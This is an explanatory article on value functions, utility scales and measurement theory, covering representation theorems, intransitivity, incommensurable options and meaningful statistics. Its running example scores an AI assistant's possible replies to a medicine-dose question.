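# Value functions: scoring situations and actions with real numbers, and calibrating the scores to human judgements

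## What a value function is

A value function is a rule that assigns a real number to each situation, or to each action available in a situation, with higher numbers for better ones. Decision analysts build value functions to help clients choose among job offers, ports or weapons. Philosophers and economists use them to define rational choice, and computer scientists use them to train machines. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes a large value function from the 1990s that scored 43 concepts for future US Air Force systems on 134 attributes.

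Value functions are attractive mostly because they are convenient. Forty-three options make 903 pairs, and a list of 903 verdicts is awkward to use. If each option has a number instead, a reader can quickly compare any two and find the best by looking for the largest number.

A user asks an AI assistant how much of a medicine to take, and the assistant can give one of four replies. Reply A states the correct dose clearly. Reply B also gives the correct dose, but in a clumsy paragraph that the user has to read twice. Reply C is a refusal to answer. Reply D states a wrong dose. A pharmacist who judges the replies might score A at 100, B at 90, C at 60 and D at 0. These scores rank the replies, and they also seem to show how much better one reply is than another. The clumsy reply appears nearly as good as the clear one, the refusal considerably worse, and the wrong dose much worse than the refusal.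 Whether the pharmacist can justify the sizes of these gaps is a harder question than whether she can rank the replies.

### States, actions and outcomes

A state, or situation, is everything that affects what happens next. In the example, it includes the user's question, the medicine, and whatever the user has said about their age, weight and other prescriptions. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here one of the four replies. An outcome is what happens as a result of the action, such as the user taking the right dose, taking the wrong one, or putting off taking any.

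A value function has two basic forms. V(s) is the score of a state s, and Q(s, a) is the score of an action a in a state s. Q depends on both because the same action can be good in one state and bad in another. For example, "Take two tablets" may be a good reply when the patient is an adult and a bad one when the patient is a small child. V can also score outcomes, because an outcome is a state that someone ends up in.

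The word "state" means different things in different fields. In decision theory, it is something outside the agent's control that helps determine the outcome, such as whether it will rain. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns from numerical feedback, it is the situation the agent faces when it acts. The letter Q comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for one particular kind of score, but Q(s, a) can represent any way of scoring actions.

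### Four quantities that share a name

Writers use "value" and "utility" for at least four different quantities. All are real numbers where higher is better, so they are easy to mix up.

In decision analysis, a riskless value function scores options whose results are certain. In the minimal definition given by Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003) in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, V represents a person's ranking if, for any two options a and b, V(a) ≥ V(b) exactly when the person considers a at least as good as b. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four replies meet this definition as well as 100, 90, 60 and 0.

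Many analysts want the gaps between scores to mean something, as well as the order. Smith and Dyer borrow a textbook case in which a new medical doctor compares assistant professorships in five cities, leaving salary and prestige aside. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. San Francisco is 40 points above Boston, while Chicago is only 15 above Ann Arbor, which means that she would see moving from Boston to San Francisco as a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Decision analysts call this stricter kind of value function "measurable", and they call what the gaps represent her "strength of preference".

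Utility, in the sense now usual in decision theory, is used instead to rank gambles. A score is a utility for a person if its expected value (the average over the possible results, each weighted by its probability) ranks gambles as the person ranks them. Suppose the assistant only half remembers the dose and would, if it answered, give reply A with probability 0.7 and reply D with probability 0.3. On the pharmacist's scores, answering has an expected score of 70, and refusing (reply C) has 60. She may still prefer the refusal without being inconsistent, because her 60 records only where a refusal falls between the worst reply and the best one, and not her reluctance to gamble with a patient. If she does, and A stays at 100 and D at 0, then her utility for C must be above 70, while her riskless value for C remains 60.

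Dyer and Sarin (1982), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, argue that a choice between risky options depends both on how strongly a person prefers one consequence to another and on the person's attitude to taking risks, and that the conventional measures of risk attitude combine the two. A utility fitted to someone's gambles may therefore not match how much better that person thinks one result is than another, so we need to check that they agree before using the first as a measure of the second.

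A reward is the number an agent is trained on for a single step or response. An engineer might give a can-collecting robot a reward of 1 for each can it picks up and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The engineer chooses these numbers, and they define the task. For an AI assistant, the reward for a reply often comes from a reward model, a network that developers have trained on human judgements to score replies.

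The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning "value function" means the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, given the agent's policy, that is, its rule for choosing what to do. The difference from reward shows up as soon as there is a second step. Let the assistant first ask the user how much the patient weighs. The question itself earns a reward of 0, and if the next turn then brings a clear and correct reply with a reward of 100, the return at γ = 0.9 is 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90. An agent that looked only at the next reward would rather refuse for 60 on the spot.

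Expected return is a forecast, so it can be wrong, and an agent improves it by comparing it with the rewards that later arrive. In tic-tac-toe, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for anything else and no discounting, the value of a position is the probability of winning from it. This number has a clear factual meaning, but it measures how good the position is only if winning was the right thing to reward. When an exchange ends after one reply, the return equals the reward, so the two are especially easy to confuse.

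### From the scores of outcomes to the score of an action

The pharmacist scored the replies directly. She could also have scored what becomes of the user and worked back. Let there be three possible outcomes: the user takes the right dose today (100), takes it tomorrow after seeing a pharmacist (60), or takes a wrong dose (0). For simplicity, let her be someone whose utilities and riskless values agree, unlike the cautious judge above. The score of a reply is then the expected score of its outcomes,

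Q(s, a) = Σ P(o | s, a) · V(o),

where P(o | s, a) is the probability of outcome o after reply a in state s, and the sum runs over the outcomes. With some invented probabilities:

| Reply | Right dose today (100) | Right dose tomorrow (60) | Wrong dose (0) | Score of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, clumsy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 90 |
| C, refusal | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 60 |
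| D, wrong dose | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the assistant refuses, 15% of users find the answer elsewhere the same day, 75% wait until tomorrow, and 10% guess and get it wrong. The sum for the refusal is therefore 0.15 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 + 0.10 × 0 = 15 + 45 + 0 = 60.

An action's score computed this way combines a belief about what will happen with a valuation of each outcome. Suppose the pharmacist learns that three in ten users guess wrongly after a refusal, and that correspondingly fewer wait. The score of C falls to 15 + 33 + 0 = 48, although she values each outcome as before. Two judges who score the refusal differently may therefore value the outcomes identically and disagree only about how users behave, and readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the disagreement is about values or behaviour.

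Scoring a reply by its expected value is a substantive choice about how to treat risk and is not mathematically required. A judge could instead score each reply by its worst possible outcome, which would give the refusal the same score as the wrong dose. Expected value gives the right ranking only if the outcome scores are utilities.

### What the number is a score of

The mathematics does not define "better". The scores in the same formula can measure quite different things.

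Most contemporary decision theorists interpret utility as a measure of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that, on this interpretation, one thing has a higher utility than another only in the sense that the person prefers it. The preference need not be selfish, since someone can prefer giving money away to spending it on dinners. In 1977, the economist Amartya Sen proposed that a person has three rankings, one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may go against even broadly understood self-interest. Anyone scoring a person's preferences has to choose which ranking to use.

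A score can instead represent how good something is for someone. The classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and a wider account would add health, knowledge or friendship. These scores can differ from preference scores because people sometimes prefer what is bad for them.

A score can also record what is better, whether or not any particular person wants it. The philosopher John Broome interprets utility as representing which things are objectively better, and suggests that one thing is better than another exactly when a rational person would prefer it. Scores of what is morally better are of this kind, since they may have to count effects on people who have no part in the choice.

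Finally, a score can record what an evaluator approves of. This is the easiest of the four to get, because one can ask the evaluator, and it is what ratings of an assistant's replies directly record. An evaluator may approve of a reply because it is true and useful, but also because it is confident and well laid out.

In the medicine example, all four rankings can differ. Suppose a user is impatient to get better and hopes to hear that a double dose is fine. He prefers reply D, which tells him so, but reply A is better for him. If he has revealed that he plans to put the medicine in somebody else's drink, the refusal is morally better than either. An annotator, someone paid to judge the outputs of an AI system, may rate D as highly as A if the two read equally well and the annotator doesn't know the correct dose. Any of the four rankings is a suitable input for a value function. But a developer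 who describes the annotator's scores as "what is good for users" is making a further claim that the scores alone don't support.

### Existence, size and source

Three questions arise about any value function, whichever of these things it scores.

Some judgements cannot be matched by any scores. If a judge ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, the score of A would have to be higher than itself. Scoring is also a problem when a judge cannot compare two things at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may be no good answer to whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more good than the life of a happy libertine, but assigning utilities to them forces an answer.

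Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" means nothing on its own. A reward or a value gets its meaning from the preferences it refers to, and two functions with very different numbers can express the same preferences.

But we can't change the numbers freely, even if we keep their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities become 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The numbers must therefore carry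 meaningful information beyond their order, and measurement theory classifies scales by what that information is.

The sizes are more controversial for riskless values. Smith and Dyer report that the economist Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. The worry is that no choice, real or hypothetical, corresponds to the judgement. Dyer replies that, in his experience, people are quite willing to compare improvements. That is somewhat reassuring for an analyst working with a client, but willingness to answer is weak evidence that the answers measure anything.

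Tying the numbers to human judgement requires getting them from people, by asking or by watching. Alignment Forum's *Utility Extraction*, a wiki entry last updated in 2020, lists three approaches: start from a database of utility functions already elicited from other people, refine a person's current function by choosing the most informative next question, or infer the function from a record of behaviour. Inference from behaviour assumes that people act consistently on their preferences, but often they do not. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen, whose algorithms the entry describes, handle this by treating inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying "true" utility function.

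That assumption is workable but strong. If the pharmacist prefers the clumsy reply to the refusal on Monday but prefers the refusal on Friday, the method counts one of those judgements as a mistake, though she may have learned something in between or may have no settled view. Calibration means adjusting scores and checking that they match human judgements in some stated sense. It has the same difficulty, because someone must decide which of her judgements the scores should match before checking them.

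## Which rankings can be written as numbers

Scores represent a judge's ranking if V(x) ≥ V(y) exactly when she considers x at least as good as y. The scores therefore must not imply a verdict that she would refuse to give. Some rankings cannot be represented this way, because their structure is incompatible with the order of the real numbers.

Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so a judge whose ranking can be written as numbers must be able to compare every pair of options, even if only to call them equally good. Economists call such a ranking complete. The ranking must also be transitive, which means that a judge who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, must rank A at least as high as C. This is because if V(A) ≥ V(B) and V(B) ≥ V(C), then V(A) ≥ V(C). Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a ranking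 as a questionnaire with one question for each pair, to which the answer is "I prefer x", "I prefer y" or "equally desirable". Completeness means that the judge answers every question, and transitivity rules out certain combinations of answers.

### Building the numbers

A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options always has a representation. One representation scores each option by the number of options ranked strictly below it. In the pharmacist's ranking of the four replies, D (the wrong dose) gets 0, C (the refusal) gets 1, B (correct but clumsy) gets 2 and A (correct and clear) gets 3.

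To see why this works in general, suppose x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, anything worse than y is also worse than x, so x's count is at least as high as y's. If x is strictly better, its count also includes y, which y's count leaves out, so x's count is higher. By completeness, there are no other cases.

Counting the options below each option doesn't work when some option has infinitely many below it. If the options can still be put in a sequence (a first, a second, a third and so on), we can number them one at a time, as Dean does in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture proofs. Each new option gets a number above, below, equal to or between those already assigned, according to its place in the ranking. A suitable number always exists, because there is another number between any two.

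Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers cannot be put in such a sequence, so doses measured in milligrams to unlimited precision need a different method. In the 1950s the economist Gerard Debreu showed that a third condition, continuity, is enough for options described by real quantities. Continuity means that if options x₁, x₂, … close in on x, options y₁, y₂, … close in on y, and each xₙ is at least as good as the matching yₙ, then x is at least as good as y. In other words, if one option is strictly better than another, it stays better after any small enough change to either.

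By Debreu's theorem, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of such options has a representation in which V is continuous. Dean proves a simple version for sets of options in which every point on the straight line between two options is also an option. The proof first shows that if x is better than y, some third option ranks strictly between them. If there were none, every midpoint would be either at least as good as x or no better than y, so one could keep halving the line from x to y with one end always at least as good as x and the other no better than y. The two ends would close in on a single point, which by continuity would be both at least as good as x and no better than y. This is impossible because x is better than y.

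The rest of the proof uses the options whose quantities are all fractions (ratios of whole numbers). These options can be listed in a sequence, so the one-at-a-time method gives them numbers. Any other option gets the smallest number that is at least as large as the number of every fractional option ranked no higher than it. If x is better than y, at least two fractional options of different rank lie between them in the ranking, so x gets a higher number than y.

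A ranking can be written as numbers without being continuous. Suppose that a medicine does more good the larger the dose, up to 50 mg, but that any dose above 50 mg is worse than none, and increasingly so as the dose rises. This ranking jumps at 50 mg, but scoring each dose d as d up to 50 and as −d above 50 represents it. However, there must be a sequence of options such that, whenever x is better than y, some member of the sequence is no better than x and no worse than y. People who work with utilities sometimes forget that any such condition is needed. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises finance textbooks for this, including one by Eugene Fama and Merton Miller that took comparability and transitivity to be sufficient.

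### A ranking that no numbers represent

A lexical ranking orders pairs of real numbers the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose each option has two features, x₁ and x₂, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Option (x₁, x₂) is better than (y₁, y₂) if x₁ > y₁, or if x₁ = y₁ and x₂ > y₂. This ranking is complete and transitive, but Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function represents it.

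Suppose a value function V represents the ranking that compares pairs by their first number and uses the second only to break ties. For every number a between 0 and 1, the option (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so there is a gap between V(a, 0) and the higher score V(a, 1). If b is greater than a, then (b, 0) is better than (a, 1), so the gap for b lies entirely above the gap for a, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction of whole numbers, because such fractions lie between any two real numbers. Choosing one from each gap gives every number from 0 to 1 a different fraction. This is impossible, because the fractions can be put in a sequence and the numbers from 0 to 1 cannot, so V does not exist.

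The ranking is not continuous. The option (0.5 + 1/n, 0) beats (0.5, 1) however large n is, but its limit, (0.5, 0), loses to (0.5, 1).

Several moral views rank some values lexically above others. James Griffin wrote that one value "trumps" another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. John Stuart Mill thought that people who know both kinds of pleasure would not give up a higher one for any quantity of a lower one. John Rawls gave basic liberties priority over economic gains, so that no increase in wealth could justify a loss of equal liberty.

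Whether a view of this kind rules out a value function depends on how finely the higher-priority value varies. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema-goer choosing among 40 rows of 50 seats, who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The score 50r − c + 1, for row r and column c, represents her ranking exactly. A value function can exist even when the lower-priority value has no upper limit, provided the higher-priority one comes in whole units. Someone who puts lives saved before any amount of comfort can score n lives and b hours of comfort as n + b/(1 + b), since b/(1 + b) is always less than 1. An absolute rule against lying is even simpler to score, because an act either breaks it or does not.

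Probabilities, however, do vary continuously. Suppose the pharmacist ranks replies by the probability that they harm the user, and by their clarity only if those probabilities are equal. If both can take any value from 0 to 1, this is the ranking that Debreu proved real numbers cannot represent. Clarity would also rarely matter, since two replies would rarely have the same probability of harm. She could instead round the probability of harm to the nearest whole percentage, h, and score each reply 2 × (100 − h) plus its clarity. This score represents a different ranking, in which replies with harm probabilities of 0.6% and 1.4% tie on harm and the clearer one ranks higher.

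Another solution is to score each option with an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number, comparing the first entries first and using later ones only to break ties. Two numbers are enough for the pharmacist's ranking, but Varma points out that some rankings can't be represented even with an infinite list.

### Transitivity and its exceptions

Instead of rounding, the pharmacist might ignore any difference in risk of less than one percentage point, but this can make her ranking circular. Suppose three replies have harm probabilities of 1.0%, 1.8% and 2.6%, and the riskier replies are clearer. She prefers the second to the first because their risks differ by less than a point and the second is clearer, and she prefers the third to the second for the same reason. But she prefers the first to the third because their risks differ by 1.6 points.

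Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder and set out to find people who follow it. He constructed five gambles in which each step down the list lowers the prize a little and raises the chance of winning it a little:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
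| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize in figures but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected that people would overlook the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but would notice the difference between a and e and take the better chance. He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Each of them chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose a over e only 15% of the time.

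Because people's choices vary from one occasion to the next, Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight students had intransitive preferences, and the violation of transitivity was statistically significant for five of them. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

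Tversky selected the eight because they showed signs of the pattern, so we cannot infer from his result how common it is. He wrote that he was asking whether anyone can produce reliable intransitivities, and under what conditions. Of 36 other students, 13 met his screening test on these gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the differences in the chance of winning.

Because Tversky's test counts majorities of choices, a person can also fail it without ever having an intransitive preference. Suppose she moves between three transitive rankings, spending a third of the time on each: a, b, c; then b, c, a; then c, a, b. She will choose a over b two thirds of the time, and will choose b over c and c over a just as often. Three voters, each with one of these rankings, produce the same cycle by majority vote.

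Such changes of mind can explain only some patterns of choices. In any transitive ranking that puts e above a, either e is above d or d is above a. The first student chose e over d 15% of the time and d over a 55% of the time, so a student switching between transitive rankings should choose e over a at most 70% of the time, or 14 times out of 20. This student did so 17 times out of 20, or 85% of the time. The excess may be real intransitivity or chance, since a student with a true rate of 70% would still choose e at least 17 times out of 20 in about one set of 20 choices in nine.

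Later researchers have mostly been sceptical that preferences are intransitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity. Birnbaum (2010) ran new tests of lexicographic semiorders and found that few people's choices fitted any version of them.

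Intransitive answers, unlike settled intransitive preferences, are easy to collect. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire that asks for 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Only 15% of the about 1,300 people who completed it gave fully transitive answers, and the median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 sets of three packages. Some of this inconsistency has little to do with what people want. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order, and many people ranked them differently against a third package even though almost everyone called the two equally good.

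The usual reply to intransitivity is that it is a mistake. Suppose someone has the first student's preferences and is holding gamble e. She will pay a cent to swap it for d, which she prefers, another cent to swap d for c, and so on through b to a. She will then pay a fifth cent to swap a for e, which leaves her with the gamble she started with and five cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. She could see it coming and stop trading, so the argument works best against people who consider one swap at a time. Rast (2024), in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?*, describes the "ought" in such arguments as advice to avoid mistakes, not a moral demand. The argument gives people a reason to revise a circular ranking before anyone turns it into scores. Many would revise it even without the threat of a loss, because people tend to be embarrassed when someone points out their intransitivities,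 as Osborne and Rubinstein note.

A few philosophers deny that even "better than" is transitive. They imagine a series of pains, each slightly milder than the one before but lasting far longer. Each seems worse than the one before, but the last, a very long mild ache, seems better than the first, a short period of agony. Nebel (2018) responds with similar series made from mixtures of good and bad experiences, where the same reasoning implies that a good outcome can be worse than one that is not good. Most people would probably rather give up one of the judgements about the pains than accept this conclusion.

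### Options that a judge cannot rank

Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose a second pharmacist agrees that A is the best reply and D the worst, but cannot rank B and C. The clumsy reply gives the user the dose, though somebody might misread it. The refusal misleads nobody and helps nobody. She might just think that the two are equally good, but there is an argument that they are not. The philosopher Ruth Chang named it the small-improvement argument. It runs as follows, with B+ standing for reply B after someone has corrected a misplaced comma:

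1. B is neither better nor worse than C.
2. B+ is better than B.
3. B+ is not better than C.
4. So B and C are not equally good either.

The last step holds because if B and C were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than C, but by premise 3, B+ is not better than C. The best-known version, by Joseph Raz, compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. If neither seems better, a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) observe that two incommensurable objects cannot share even an ordinal scale, where only the order of the numbers matters, because C's number would have to be neither higher than, lower than, nor equal to B's.

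The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is about premises 1 and 3. The most deflationary response is that the pharmacist doesn't know which reply is better, and has mistaken having no verdict for the verdict that neither is better. This is rather convincing for these two replies, since much of her difficulty is factual. If she learned that one user in a thousand misreads B, and that one in ten guesses after a refusal, she might well judge B better. The response is less convincing for Raz's careers, where someone could know a great deal about both lives and still be unable to rank them. A defender can say that this person doesn't know how much each thing matters, but it's not clear what they could find out that would help.

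John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that B is better than C. Premises 1 and 3 would then not be true, and the argument would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists several philosophers who find this explanation attractive because it relies only on vagueness, which everyone already accepts, and not on a further and more mysterious phenomenon.

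Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. Under what he called the collapsing principle, x is better than y if it is false that y is better than x but not false that x is better than y. If B improves step by step, it eventually becomes clearly better than C. If there were a zone along the way where neither is better, its upper edge would presumably be vague. At that edge, it would be false that C is better, and neither true nor false that the improved B is better. By the principle, the improved B would then be better, so the edge would not be vague. But the principle is doubtful, and critics have published several counterexamples. Vagueness may still be the right account of many hard comparisons, even if it is not the only possible one.

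Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that options like these are beyond comparison. She argues that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose there is a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. So Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. An obvious objection is that similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

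These disagreements affect what an analyst should do with the second pharmacist. If she merely doesn't know how B and C compare, there is one correct value function, and it makes sense to assign probabilities to the candidates and gather evidence. If B and C are on a par, there is no hidden fact to assign probabilities to. Vagueness is an intermediate case, in which several functions are acceptable ways of making "better" precise and nothing singles out one of them. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, connects parity, like vagueness, with a set of rankings. On this view, two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one, and one thing is better if everyone ought to prefer it.

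### Several functions instead of one

If a judge cannot rank every pair of options, a set of value functions can represent the rankings she does make. She ranks option x at least as high as y exactly when V(x) ≥ V(y) for every function V in the set. If the functions disagree about the order of two options, she has no ranking of them.

Any transitive ranking in which each option counts as at least as good as itself can be represented by a set of functions, however many pairs of options it leaves uncompared. In such a set, x is at least as good as y exactly when every function scores x at least as high as y. To build one, define a function for each option z that gives 1 to everything at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x gets a 1 wherever y does. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for z = y gives 1 to y and 0 to x,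 so at least one function scores x lower. This set needs a function for every option, but a much smaller set is often enough.

For the second pharmacist, two functions are enough. V₁ gives more weight to getting the dose to the user, and V₂ to avoiding misunderstandings:

| Reply | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A, clear | 100 | 100 |
| B, clumsy | 90 | 55 |
| B+, clumsy with a correction | 91 | 56 |
| C, refusal | 60 | 70 |
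| D, wrong dose | 0 | 0 |

Both functions put A at the top and D at the bottom, and both put B+ above B. But V₁ ranks B above C and V₂ ranks C above B, so she has no ranking of B and C. She has no ranking of B+ and C either, because correcting the comma raises the score on V₂ only to 56, which is still below C's 70. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and no single function can produce it. If a thorough rewrite raised B's score on V₂ above 70, she would rank B above C.

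The same idea works for gambles. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dropped completeness and kept the other axioms that economists use to derive utilities. They proved that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in some set. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are the utilities in that set, and the assistant half remembers the dose, so answering produces reply A with probability p and reply D otherwise. The expected utility of answering is 100p on both functions, while that of refusing is 60 on one and 70 on the other. The pharmacist wants the assistant to answer if p is 0.7 or more and to refuse if p is 0.6 or less. Between those values, she has no preference either way.

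A set of functions does not always settle her choice. If only B and C are available, she can rule out neither. Amartya Sen suggests that a choice is justified as long as nothing else on offer is better, which permits both. But she could then permissibly swap B+ for C and later C for B, ending with a reply she considers worse than the one she started with. Broome thinks this need not be irrational if she changed her mind between the swaps, though she would be in a puzzling position if she endorsed both at once.

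An analyst who needs a single score could take a weighted average of the two functions. With a weight of w on V₁ and 1 − w on V₂, reply B scores 55 + 35w and reply C scores 70 − 10w. B scores higher if w is more than one third, and C scores higher if it is less. The average preserves every ranking the pharmacist gave, but it also ranks B and C, which she declined to do, and their order depends on a weight she did not supply.

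## When a statement about scores means anything

Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for replies D, C, B and A fit the pharmacist's ranking as well as scores of 0, 60, 90 and 100 do. "A is twice as good as C" is true of the first set and false of the second, so it describes the choice of numbers rather than the replies. "A is better than C" is true of both sets. Measurement theory has a general test for distinguishing the two kinds of statement.

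### Three types of scale

The test goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by which changes to the numbers leave them representing the same facts. Such a change is called an admissible transformation. For example, multiplying by 2.54 converts lengths from inches to centimetres without losing any information.

On an ordinal scale, the scores represent only an order. The admissible transformations are the strictly increasing ones, which keep higher scores higher and equal scores equal.

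On an interval scale, the scores also represent the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The admissible transformations replace each score V with aV + b, where a is positive. Temperature is the standard example, since multiplying a Celsius reading by 1.8 and adding 32 converts it to Fahrenheit.

On a ratio scale, zero also has a fixed meaning, so only multiplication by a positive number is admissible. Mass is an example, because zero kilograms is also zero pounds.

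Stevens also defined a nominal scale type, in which numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. A value function is never merely nominal, because it must represent at least an order.

The types also differ in how many scores a judge can choose freely. An anchor is a reference point with a chosen score. On a ratio scale, one anchor with a score other than zero fixes every other score. On an interval scale, two anchors are needed, so a pharmacist who sets D at 0 and A at 100 has also fixed the scores of B and C. On an ordinal scale, she could still put B and C anywhere between the anchors, as long as B stays above C.

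Stevens did not explain why these types should arise and not others. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) reviews later mathematical work that partly explains this. If the scores can be any real numbers, admissible transformations can move any score to any other, and fixing a limited number of anchors determines all the other scores, then the scale must be a ratio scale, an interval scale, or a type between the two.

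A statement about scores is meaningful if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. Suppose D, C, B and A score 0, 60, 90 and 100 on an interval scale. The gap between C and B is then three times the gap between B and A (30 against 10). If we double every score and add 50, the scores become 50, 170, 230 and 250. The gaps are now 60 and 20, so the statement is still true. But the ratio of A's score to C's falls from 1.67 to 1.47, so a statement about that ratio is meaningless on this scale. A meaningful statement can still be false. For example, "D is better than A" is meaningful on all three types of scale, but the pharmacist rejects it.

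The scale type depends on what the numbers represent. In tic-tac-toe, the probability of winning from a position has no admissible transformation, because 0.5 means winning half the time and no other number does. The same numbers are ordinal if a player uses them only to rank positions. Narens and Luce add that nobody fully understands when invariance is an adequate test of meaningfulness. The test also relies on a prior claim about the scale type, so anyone can make a statement pass by declaring, perhaps wrongly, that the scores form a ratio scale.

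### How averaging reverses a comparison

Suppose a developer compares two assistants by their average score. The first always refuses (reply C). The second gives the clear, correct reply A half the time and the wrong dose D the other half. If D, C, B and A score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first assistant averages 2 and the second 2.5. If they score 1, 3, 3.5 and 4, the replies keep the same order, but the first assistant averages 3 and the second still averages 2.5. On an ordinal scale both sets of scores are equally good, so it is meaningless to say that one assistant has the higher average.

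We can see what decides the comparison by building up the average from the bottom of the scale. Every reply earns at least D's score. Replies that are C or better also earn the gap between D and C, and so on:

average = V(D) + [V(C) − V(D)] · P(C or better) + [V(B) − V(C)] · P(B or better) + [V(A) − V(B)] · P(A),

where P is the share of the assistant's replies. The first assistant earns all of the first gap and none of the others, while the second earns half of every gap. The first therefore has the higher average exactly when the step from D up to C is larger than the step from C up to A. The ranking contains no information about this. On the pharmacist's scores of 0, 60, 90 and 100, the steps are 60 and 40, so the assistant that always refuses comes out ahead.

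The formula also shows when no rescoring can reverse a comparison. If one assistant has at least as large a share of replies at or above every level, its average is at least as high whatever the sizes of the gaps. If instead the other assistant has a larger share at some level, we can put that assistant ahead by making the gap just below that level large enough. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. In the following table, the first assistant dominates the second, even though the second gives reply B more often:

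| | A | B | C | D | C or better | B or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Second assistant | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 70% |

Stevens thought that researchers should respect such limits. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes his rule as using only statistics that are invariant to changes between legitimate representations. For ordinal scores this permits the median, the middle score when the scores are in order, because an increasing transformation leaves the same case in the middle. *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2019) recommends the median for this reason, but most researchers use averages. The paper cites a survey of three psychology journals in 2016, in which every article that analysed ratings from an ordinal scale used ordinary linear regression,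 which compares averages.

The median has a serious drawback for choices that involve risk. An assistant that gives A 51% of the time and D 49% of the time has a median reply of A, so by this measure it beats an assistant that always refuses. Few pharmacists would accept that ranking, but no rescoring can reverse it, because the median ignores how bad the bad replies are, which is often what a developer most needs to know.

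### What different uses require

The scale a developer needs depends on what the scores are for.

| Use | Scale needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several certain options | Ordinal | Every increasing transformation leaves the same option on top |
| Averaging over chance | Interval | The relative sizes of the gaps decide which average is higher |
| Saying that one option is "twice as good" as another | Ratio | Moving the zero changes the ratio |
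| Applying a cut-off for acceptability | Ordinal, if the cut-off is itself an option | The cut-off moves with the scores |
| Summing over people | Interval, with the same unit for everyone | Stretching one person's scores can change which total is higher |

An interval scale is not enough for averaging over chance, because the scores must also be utilities.

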